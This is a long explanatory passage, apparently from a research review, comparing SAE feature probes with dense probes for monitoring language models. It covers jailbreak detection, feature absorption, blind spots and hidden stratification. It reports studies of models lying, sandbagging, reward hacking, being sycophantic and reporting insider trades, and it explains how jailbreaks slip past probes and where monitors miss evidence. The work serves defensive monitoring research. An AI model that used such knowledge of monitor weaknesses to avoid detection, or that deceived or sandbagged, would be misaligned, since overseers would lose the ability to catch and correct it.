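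For example, suppose every harmful training prompt contains violent words, which the SAE has a feature for, and a direction in the reconstruction error tracks the user's intent. The two cues agree throughout the training data, so the error adds nothing about the label once the features are known. If a new jailbreak hides the violent words, only the error still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A safety team that measured the lost information on familiar data would find none, but its monitor, which uses only the features, would miss the new attack.

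The researchers suspect a mixture of explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. If it is, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. The SAE may also represent spurious correlations as cleanly as the true signal, in which case limiting the number of features would not favor the true signal.

The features did help the team clean the data. One of those that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the dense probe's near-perfect score on unfamiliar data is partly due to the SAE. Even so, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and several failures elsewhere.

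### Four difficult conditions

A single task could be a bad match for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, ranging from grammar to whether a headline made the front page, under four conditions that make a dense probe hard to train.

| Condition | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5 to 95 percent of the total |
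| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped |
| Distribution shift | Test prompts translated, reworded or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks |

For scarce data and class imbalance, they asked whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five other methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. If a dense probe scored 0.90 in validation and 0.91 in the test, and an SAE probe scored 0.92 and 0.89, adding the SAE probe would change the choice and lower the final result by 0.02. Choosing the method on validation data prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever scores best on the test data.

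With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Under the harder conditions, it picked SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. Validation data would be misleading when labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those two conditions. The SAE probe did worse on average in both.

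A feature that detects a phrase in one language can miss it in another. The best feature for recognising the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its published label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate that the response depends on the language.

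In an earlier write-up, they had reported advantages for SAE probes with very small datasets and corrupted labels. They became more negative about SAE probes because these and other advantages shrank or disappeared whenever they put the same effort into the alternatives. For example, one SAE feature seemed to expose wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, where a panel of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels, but logistic regression also flagged such sentences.

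The largest reversal concerned how to combine tokens. When the SAE probes read each feature's maximum over the whole prompt instead of its value on the last token, their share of wins rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the dense probes in that comparison still read only the last token. The researchers then gave the dense probe a way to use the whole prompt:

score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + a_T(v·x_T)

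Here x₁ to x_T are the activations on the prompt's T tokens, and v is a list of weights like an ordinary probe's. The numbers a₁ to a_T, which add up to 1, are how much each token counts, as determined by a second learned list of weights. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent when the baselines included these *attention probes*.

The study may still put feature-based probes at a slight disadvantage. All the main probes read layer 20, which the researchers chose because the dense methods did best there. If another layer had a single clean feature for some task, a sparse probe would gain more from moving to that layer than a dense probe, which can combine many weak signals.

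### Where features did better

Anthropic had reported more favourable results in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. The training text was written by a language model, and the SAEs had been trained on extra biology text. On synthetic test prompts, classifiers using each feature's maximum activation did as well as classifiers on the raw activations, or slightly better. On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw activations.

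On prompts written by people, however, raw activations did slightly better than features in the larger of the two models Anthropic's researchers tested. They suspect that taking each feature's maximum encourages overfitting to synthetic text, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. For the comparison, they also took the maximum of each entry in the raw activations, which Kantamneni and colleagues criticise as a weak baseline. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

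Its clearest finding is that features made the classifier's reliance on accidental patterns in the training prompts easy to find, but didn't protect against it. A feature for academic formatting, active on phrases about word counts and italics, pushed the classifier strongly towards "harmless" because such phrases were common in the harmless training prompts. The researchers wrote three suffixes in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier labelled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless, and so did the classifier on raw activations.

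In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, OpenAI's Tillman and Mossing also found an advantage for features. They monitored a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence and false answers, and classified the sentiment of film reviews. Probes that read the maximum value of each of about 1,000 features across all tokens generally beat ordinary probes on the last token. Film reviews were an exception when labels were few, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment and the other tokens add noise. For harassment, ten features were enough for competitive results when training data were plentiful.

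They then trained probes on English and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on one format, either single passages or conversations, and tested them on the other. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data in two of four cases. The SAE probes did especially poorly on other languages, which agrees with the French "living room" result but not with Anthropic's. The study included no attention probes, so pooling may explain the features' advantage on familiar data.

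Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the strongest result for features, which comes from a system in commercial use. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. It could not train on customers' real data, so all the training text was synthetic. Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to check each token for these personal details.

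On real messages, the classifier using SAE features found more of the personal data than classifiers using raw activations, and it lost much less of its performance going from synthetic to real text. It also outperformed attention probes, including one using SAE features. SAE features generally remained better than raw activations when labels were corrupted, but raw activations were better on English-only data from the training distribution.

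The classifiers differ in ways that matter for a monitor limited to a few features.

| Study | Features read | How it combined tokens | Features against dense probes on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 | Mainly maximum | Worse |
| Bricken and colleagues | All, with a penalty on large weights | Maximum | Better on translated text, slightly worse on human-written text |
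| Tillman and Mossing | About 1,000 | Maximum | Worse in two of four cases |
| Goodfire | All 32,768 | Judged each token separately | Better |

Features did best in the two studies whose classifiers could use the whole dictionary. This is evidence that an SAE's encoder can turn activations into a more useful form, as in the earlier discussion of usable information. Because these classifiers weren't limited to a few features, their success doesn't support the idea that reading few features prevents a classifier from learning accidental patterns.

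Pooling explains part of the disagreement, but not Goodfire's result, since that task involved no pooling. Goodfire suggests that the change from synthetic to real text was larger than the shifts in earlier studies, and that its smaller dictionary may have split concepts less. Japanese text, which Llama handles less well, may also have contributed, and so may the type of classifier. Goodfire's best feature classifier was a random forest, which decides by comparing one input at a time with a threshold. This suits features much better than raw entries, because a single feature often stands for something. However, Goodfire also tried logistic regression on both features and raw entries, and kept the classifier that worked best for each.

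### Learning from a handful of cases

The risk of picking features that match the labels by luck is greatest when examples are few. Suppose a designer has three harmful texts, three harmless ones and an SAE with 131,072 features, and that each feature fires in 10 percent of texts regardless of their content. A given feature fires in all three harmful texts and none of the harmless ones with probability

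0.1³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0007

About 96 features would therefore look like perfect detectors by chance. Harmless texts are easy to collect, though, and with 100 of them the expected number of such features falls to about 0.003. A feature that still separates the texts perfectly may respond to something else the three harmful texts share, such as their topic.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether extra negative examples improve several kinds of probe, including ones that read 1,024 SAE features. The probes learned to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, instead of the same number as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. It also raised the share of spam caught at a one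 percent false-positive rate by 9 percentage points. But when the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share caught by 3 points.

They also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many hurt performance on average, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, but SAE probes kept improving. This could make features attractive to a safety team with only a few real cases. However, spam is a simple concept, and a model may be unable to write varied examples of misconduct that nobody understands well.

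*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a toxicity detector built from SAE features kept about 99 percent of its full-data performance when the researchers used only a tenth of the labelled data to find the features. This figure doesn't show how the detector compares with a dense probe trained on the same tenth. Kantamneni and colleagues included dense baselines in their scarce-data tests and found that SAE probes brought no average gain at any training-set size.

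When labels are scarce, asking the model a question may work better than either approach. Tillman and Mossing added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after each text and trained a dense probe on the last token. This method needed fewer examples than their other probing methods and generalised at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four cases. However, it requires an extra run of the model, and a deceptive model might recognise the question as a test. Combining the question with SAE features did not improve results substantially further.

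### Does a failed sparse probe count against the SAE?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that experiments like Google DeepMind's test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE broke every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, Marks says, sparse probes on its features might not generalise much better than dense ones. If depending on such concepts doesn't help classifiers generalise, that weakens a hope about interpretability in general.

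Neel Nanda, who worked on both the Google DeepMind study and the one with 113 tasks, replied that the size of the gap still matters. Safety teams need to detect harmful intent, and a dense probe finds a direction for it that the SAE does not provide. The SAE is less useful in practice whether the model has no such concept or the SAE failed to learn it. Nanda added that this was only one of many results behind the more negative view of SAEs.

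Artificial data can help separate the two explanations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested classifiers on new combinations of familiar concepts. In training, concept A appeared with B, and B with C, but A never appeared with C. The classifier had to predict whether A was strong. A probe can succeed in training by relying on signs of B, but this shortcut fails when A appears with C.

With up to 500 concepts, a dense probe was right on 83 percent of the new combinations. A classifier on codes from a sparse search was right on about 97 percent when the search used the true directions and 92 percent when it learned its own. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the dense probe.

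This partly answers Marks. Accurate features can generalise much better than a dense probe, so the problem here is the SAEs' poor directions. But the researchers made the label depend on exactly one concept, which is the most favourable case for features. Nobody knows whether harmful intent also depends on close to one concept, and if it doesn't, Marks's prediction could still hold.

The SAE may also contain good features that the usual search misses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. On the training dataset, the best single features were about 80 percent accurate and dense probes about 90 percent. Both were erratic on four other datasets, and the dense probe did badly on questions about celebrities. At one layer, the SAE had good features for three of these datasets, but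 they weren't the ones that ranked highest in training. Adding more features from the training ranking improved results on familiar data but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

### Dense probes that follow vocabulary

The near-perfect dense probe in the Google DeepMind study is not typical. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained dense classifiers on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts, using seven models. Accuracy was above 98 percent on prompts from the same sources. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, accuracy ranged from 0 to 43 percent, so the classifiers misclassified most of these prompts as harmless. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate on the familiar data.

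Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labeled these prompts harmless only 8 to 37 percent of the time. When a language model reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

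These figures depend on a fixed threshold. If all scores drop on a new dataset, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to zero even if the probe still ranks them above harmless ones. The tests with reworded prompts are better evidence because they change the form of the text but not its harmless meaning.

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of dense probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. A score that far below 0.5 means the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones, so the remaining text must have contained misleading cues. To fix this, the paper proposes training on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, and a small pilot study gave encouraging results.

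Smith and colleagues had done something similar. Their training data included harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words, so a probe could not succeed by spotting the text alone. This probably explains much of the difference between their dense probe and the ones that failed. It also suggests that well-chosen training examples can do what researchers had hoped a short list of features would do. Features can depend on particular words just as dense probes can, as the English-only "living room" feature shows.

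### Choosing directions by their meaning

Marks proposes a fairer test of interpretability, in which people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier can use. Marks and colleagues had earlier removed gender-related features from a classifier meant to identify people's professions, without needing extra data in which gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

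Kantamneni and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Both gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so irrelevant features were not the main cause of that drop.

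Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had more success with *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds of deception. In one test, the model reported on its insider trading, and in another, it deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). They kept the 100 components with the most variance and tried different ways of choosing which ones the probe could use.

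| What the probe read | Insider trading report, AUROC | Sandbagging, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components that a language model judged likely to transfer (19) | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new task (13 or 14) | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row used some of the answers, so it shows what a good choice could achieve, not how well a monitor would do on a new kind of deception. In all three rows, the probe's weights came only from the role-played examples. The full activation therefore contained the useful information, but training on one kind of deception put too much weight on directions that didn't transfer.

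Choosing the components with the most variance or the largest weights in the original probe did not help on these two tasks. SAE features are usually chosen by how well they separate the training classes, which could fail for the same reason. The language model instead read examples from both ends of each component and rated whether the contrast would apply beyond role-play. Its selection closed 78 percent of the gap between the first and last rows for insider trading, but only 25 percent for sandbagging, which was least like the training data.

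Yoo and Skapars used only one model and one source of training data, and they used principal components rather than SAE features. Their result still supports a narrower form of the original argument, that a classifier can generalise better from a few directions than from the full activation if someone chooses those directions for their meaning.

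## Which warning signs are a few features most likely to miss?

A monitor can do well on average and still miss one kind of misconduct every time. Suppose a safety team tests a monitor on 1,000 harmful transcripts of four kinds and measures its *recall*, the share of real cases it catches.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | 500 | 495 | 99% |
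| Cheating on tests | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Unauthorised access | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Concealing mistakes | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 938 | 93.8% |

The gap is also hard to see in AUROC. If the monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 on the first three kinds and scores concealment exactly like harmless text, its overall AUROC is 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.5 ≈ 0.97. Another monitor that caught 90 percent of every kind would have lower average recall, so a team choosing by the average would reject it. The average also depends on the mix of cases. If concealment made up half of all misconduct after deployment, the first monitor's recall would fall to about 49 percent.

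Medical researchers call this problem *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets of patients. For example, a classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to recognise the chest drain that doctors use as treatment. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained such a classifier on X-rays in which every patient had both a collapsed lung and a drain, or neither. Its accuracy was 33 percent in the worst of the four groups, compared with 56 percent after training on balanced groups.

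Lie detectors have similar gaps. Moustafa and colleagues trained a dense probe on a general collection of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. It caught 99 percent of the model's lies about itself, 10 percent of its lies about knowing a user's gender, and none of its denials that it knew how to do something hazardous. A probe trained on those denials caught 81 percent, but it read activations from a follow-up question, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

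The probe also caught 76 percent of false multiple-choice answers, but its AUROC on them was only 0.31, so it must have flagged well over half of the honest answers too. Recall is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

These gaps affected a probe that could read the whole activation. A monitor that reads a short list of features can have others.

### General features with silent exceptions

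Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ for deception and x₂ for forging test results. Every forgery is also a deception, so ordinary deception gives (1, 0) and forgery gives (1, 1). An SAE with a separate feature for each entry needs both features to represent a forgery. It needs only one if its forgery feature points along (0.71, 0.71) and has a strength of 1.41. The encoder then computes the deception feature as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for ordinary deception and 0 for forgery.

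Both versions reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second uses fewer active features and less total strength, so training favours it. The deception feature will look accurate to anyone who reads the examples it fires on, but it does not fire on any forgery. Neither FVU nor downstream loss shows the problem, because the reconstruction is perfect.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this *feature absorption* and proved that it lowers the training loss when one concept always implies another. They also simulated a general concept present in 25 percent of activations and a specific concept present in 5 percent, which occurred only when the general one did. The SAE's general feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, so it missed a fifth of its cases. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered them all.

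The paper looked for absorption in real models using spelling, where the right answers are known. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that fires on words starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature points only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, but it is about five times as strong, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the general feature usually does. Deleting the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Deleting it had no such effect if its part along the "starts with S" direction was removed first, so the model was using that part.

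Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. No single SAE feature matched the dense probe on this task. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it.

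*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists absorption among the usual tests for SAEs. SAEBench's version, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains it, is the share of a concept's cases that its main feature misses but other features cover. If the main feature misses three of ten cases and other features cover those three, the score is 30 percent. A monitor that watches only the main feature loses those three cases, although a classifier that reads the whole dictionary can still use them.

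*Feature splitting* is easier to handle. A concept with one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l". A probe using both features did much better than a probe using either alone, so a designer who adds features one at a time will notice the improvement.

Absorbed cases may be scattered over too many features for this to work. If a general feature catches 80 percent of cases and the rest are split equally among 200 specific features, each specific feature adds only 0.1 percentage points. A list of 16 features, one general and 15 specific, would catch 81.5 percent of cases.

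### Do features labelled "deception" fire when a model lies?

Spelling is very different from misconduct, and there is less evidence about safety features. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying about their role helped them win. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then examined Gemma features whose automatic labels concerned dishonesty. A feature for "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably, but those for "deception and manipulation" and "deception and betrayal" did not fire in most of the examples.

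Absorption could explain this if the model's SAE had a more specific feature for bluffing in games. The labels may also be wrong, or the model may represent a lie in a game differently from other deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

A second test compared responses that carried out an insider trade with responses that refused. SAE features taken together separated the two groups, but the features with the largest differences concerned things like securities regulation and "quantity fields in structured data". These features may have detected only that the response contained a trade order.

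*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for silent exceptions more broadly, without relying on labels. For each feature, a language model was given 15 passages on which the feature fired and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages on which it fires. Among 1,347 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly matched passages don't explain these failures. Human judges found 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for held-out real examples.

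About 6 percent of the features that looked trustworthy had poor sensitivity. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A larger dictionary reduces reconstruction error but can make each feature less reliable for detecting warning signs.

Rewording a text can also make a feature disappear. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts and checked which features of GPT-2 SAEs stayed active. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, so a small change in wording can push a feature just below the cutoff. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 1 percent for those farthest above it.

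Sensitivity fell most for the less common features, from 0.645 to 0.497, when the researchers raised the number of features the SAE could keep from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. But the higher limit also includes weak activations that the lower one would have excluded, and these are the easiest to lose. If the scores stay the same, raising the limit can't remove a feature that was already among the top 32. A monitor that raises an alarm only on strong activations may therefore lose little sensitivity.

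Neither study covers the rarest warning signs, such as a feature that fires on one token in a million. The features Huang and colleagues call "rare" fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, and Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens.

### Too few active features

An SAE with too few active features can also learn the wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five artificial concepts, an average of two of which were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active features) of 2 learned all five correctly. When the L0 was lowered to 1.8, the features for four of the concepts each absorbed part of the fifth, which tended to appear with them. When the fifth concept instead tended to be absent if the others were present, the four features each acquired a negative amount of it.

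As in the earlier example of shell commands and concealment, mixing concepts lowers the error when the SAE can't activate enough features. In a larger simulation, an average of 11 concepts were present, but the SAE could activate only five features. Its mixed features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

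A monitor may miss a warning sign in an unusual setting. Suppose concealment rarely appears in recipes, and the SAE's concealment feature has the direction (0.89, −0.45), where the first entry stands for concealment and the second for recipes. Concealment of strength 1 alone gives a reading of 0.89. If recipes are also present with strength 2, the reading falls to 0.89 − 0.90 = −0.01, which ReLU sets to zero. A test set with no concealment in recipes would not reveal the problem.

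Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B to find a suitable L0 for real models. They then tested sparse probes on the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The probes did best when the SAE's L0 was around 200. Many public SAEs, including some for much larger models, have an L0 below 100.

They also propose a check that needs no labels. It averages the absolute cosine between every pair of directions in the dictionary, on the reasoning that mixed features overlap more:

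c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features

In the simulations, c was lowest at the correct L0. On Gemma, c was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one.

Different concepts may need different L0s. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma features seemed cleaner and others more mixed. Chanin and colleagues had found the cleanest first-letter features at an L0 of only 25 to 100, depending on the layer. A monitor can still use just 16 features when the SAE's L0 is raised, but a reviewer who wants to see every feature active on a token will have more to read.

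### Information that no linear reader can use

Dense probes avoid absorption and mixed features because they don't use the dictionary. But like sparse probes, they are linear classifiers, so they can't use information held only in combinations of their inputs.

Suppose two entries of an activation, a and b, are each +1 or −1, and a case is harmful when they have the same sign. Harmful cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average zero on each entry. Any weights that raise the score of one harmful case lower the score of the other by the same amount, so every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. A classifier that multiplies a by b separates the groups perfectly.

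SAE features help only if their directions match the combination of a and b. Together, a feature along (1, 1) and another along (−1, −1) would fire on all the harmful cases and none of the harmless ones. If the SAE instead has separate features for positive and negative values of a and b, a logistic regression on them still has an AUROC of 0.5.

Fel and colleagues found codes of this kind while studying what happens to a concept when training discourages a model from relying on it. In one experiment with an image model, the concept was the background of a bird photograph. At the layer where the researchers intervened, a newly trained linear probe could barely detect the background, with an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read it again because the model's nonlinear steps had converted the code back. In a small simulated network,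 linear probes explained at most 1.4 percent of the variation in a concept the network still used, while a nonlinear probe explained 99 percent.

The reason that more training data doesn't help a linear probe is short. If every entry of the code h is uncorrelated with the concept c, then so is every weighted sum of the entries:

Cov(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, c) = w₁Cov(h₁, c) + w₂Cov(h₂, c) + … = 0

Such codes may be uncommon in language models. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), newly trained linear probes could still detect the concept, but the original probe was less reliable. For sycophancy, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 as the concept's direction moved during training. A monitor with a fixed list of features could lose accuracy in the same way,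 so its designers should retest it after each round of training. If a refitted linear probe also fails, they can try a nonlinear probe at the same layer or a linear one at a later layer.

### Evidence at the wrong token

A monitor has to compress over tokens as well as directions. Some monitors use only the activation at the prompt's final token, on the assumption that it summarises the rest of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three models. Each probe reduced that activation to 64 numbers and used them to classify the prompt. Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on plain harmful requests, the same requests inside jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that sound alarming.

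| Model | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks caught with 1,024 numbers | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

Letting the probe keep 16 times as many numbers helped a little on Llama, hardly at all on Mistral, and made detection worse on OLMo3. To see why, Doda took the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average missed jailbreak and measured how much of it the 64-number probe could read:

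readable share = ‖part of the direction the probe can read‖² ÷ ‖whole direction‖²

The probe could read only 2.4 to 3.5 percent of the squared length. A small share is to be expected, because in an activation with 4,096 entries, 64 directions chosen at random would capture on average 64/4,096, or 1.6 percent, of any given direction. Even for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, which the probe had learned to detect, the share was only 9 to 13 percent. Comparing the shares for the missed jailbreaks and the plain harmful prompts is more informative, and suggests that the probe had learned what distinguishes plain requests, while the missed jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts in other ways.

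Much of the missing evidence was at earlier tokens. Doda could locate the original request in 35 to 55 percent of the missed jailbreaks, depending on the model. In all of these, the same probe raised an alarm at the request but not at the end. On Llama, its average score fell from 0.998 at the request to 0.174 at the end.

Taking the highest score over all tokens doesn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless prompt in the test as well as every jailbreak. A stricter threshold would do little to separate the two, since the harmless prompts' highest scores on Llama also averaged 0.998. Feature monitors that keep each feature's maximum risk the same false alarms.

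Doda got better results by using the order of the tokens. The method compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers, then fitted one model to how those numbers changed from token to token in harmful prompts and another to how they changed in harmless ones. It classified a new prompt by which model fit it better. It caught 97 to 98 percent of the jailbreaks and flagged 6 to 15 percent of the harmless prompts. This method also used 64 numbers per token, so keeping the right tokens mattered more here than keeping more directions. Doda presents it as a diagnosis rather than a finished monitor.

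### Testing each kind of misconduct separately

To find these gaps, a safety team should set one alarm threshold that gives a low false-alarm rate on harmless text, such as one percent, and report recall for each kind of misconduct at that threshold. The harmless text should include difficult cases, such as fiction about deceit or questions about security. Measuring such a low rate takes many examples. With 1,000 harmless transcripts, a one percent rate means only about ten false alarms, and chance alone can easily change that number by three.

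Each kind of misconduct needs enough cases too. If a monitor catches all five examples of one kind, its true recall could still be as low as 55 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that recall is at least 90 percent would require catching 29 out of 29. For rare misconduct, a team may have to write extra examples and report the results on those separately from the results on real cases.

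The team can then vary one thing at a time. Paraphrasing tests whether features depend on wording, and moving the same evidence to different parts of a transcript tests how the monitor combines tokens. Putting familiar misconduct in unfamiliar settings can expose features that mix concepts. When the monitor misses a case, the team can check whether a probe that reads all the SAE's features catches it, to learn whether the SAE or the short list of features lost the relevant information.

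Some subtypes won't have a name until someone finds them. *Hidden Stratification* describes three ways to look for such groups in medical images: labelling the data more finely, examining errors for patterns, and using algorithms to find clusters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures don't always follow the available categories, so developers' existing records may not be enough. For a feature monitor, a good place to start is the cases that a dense probe catches and the features miss. Chanin and colleagues found their absorbed words by searching such cases.

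## Can a monitor stay readable without losing accuracy?

A feature monitor uses the same short list of features to raise an alarm and to explain it. Other designs can keep more of the signal. They differ in what they keep, who or what chooses it, and how much of it a person can check.

| Design | What it keeps | Who or what chose it | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe, explained by features | The full activation for the alarm, active features for the explanation | Labels set the probe's weights, and SAE training set the features | The features, which may not be the probe's reason |
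| One direction from labelled examples | One number per token | The people who wrote the examples | The examples and the texts that score highest |
| The model's own neurons | A selection of neurons | The model's training, then a person or an AI agent | What makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the output |
| Sentences | A few hundred words per token | Training to rebuild the activation | Claims about the input text, but not claims about the model's reasoning |
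| Concepts read by a decoder | 16 concepts per token | Training to predict later text | The concepts available for each answer |

### A dense probe for the alarm, features for the explanation

Dense probes did better than feature probes on jailbreaks and on agents' tool calls, so an obvious design uses a dense probe to raise the alarm. The probe scores every token. When a score passes the threshold, the SAE encodes the activation at that token, and a reviewer sees the labels of the active features. The alarm is as accurate as the probe, and the SAE can be large or slow because it runs only on flagged tokens.

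The explanation matters because the reviewer has to decide what to do next. Lindsey writes that investigations of Claude's misconduct often hinge on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But the active features may have little to do with why the probe fired. To see this, we can substitute the SAE's description of the activation into the probe's sum:

w·x + c = (w·b + c) + z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

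Each feature contributes its strength zᵢ times the dot product of its direction and the probe's weights. The last term is the contribution of the reconstruction error, which has no label.

In the first worked example, the activation was (3, 4, 2, 1), and the SAE kept features for shell commands and file permissions but lost concealment. Suppose the probe's weights are (0, 0, 0.5, 4) and its constant is −3. The probe then computes 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, which gives a score of 0.88 and sets off the alarm.

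| Part of the activation | Strength | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 5 | 0 |
| File permissions | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | no label | 4 |

If the monitor lists features by strength, a reviewer will read "shell commands" first, although that feature had no effect on the alarm. Listing them by contribution would put "file permissions" first. Even then, the reviewer would miss four fifths of the reason for the alarm unless the monitor also reports how much came from the error. Calculating that share takes almost no compute, and if it is large, the reviewer should not trust the explanation.

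The split is exact only for linear probes, and a different SAE would divide the same score differently. A reviewer also can't tell from the split whether the probe has learned to detect misconduct or something that happened to accompany it in training.

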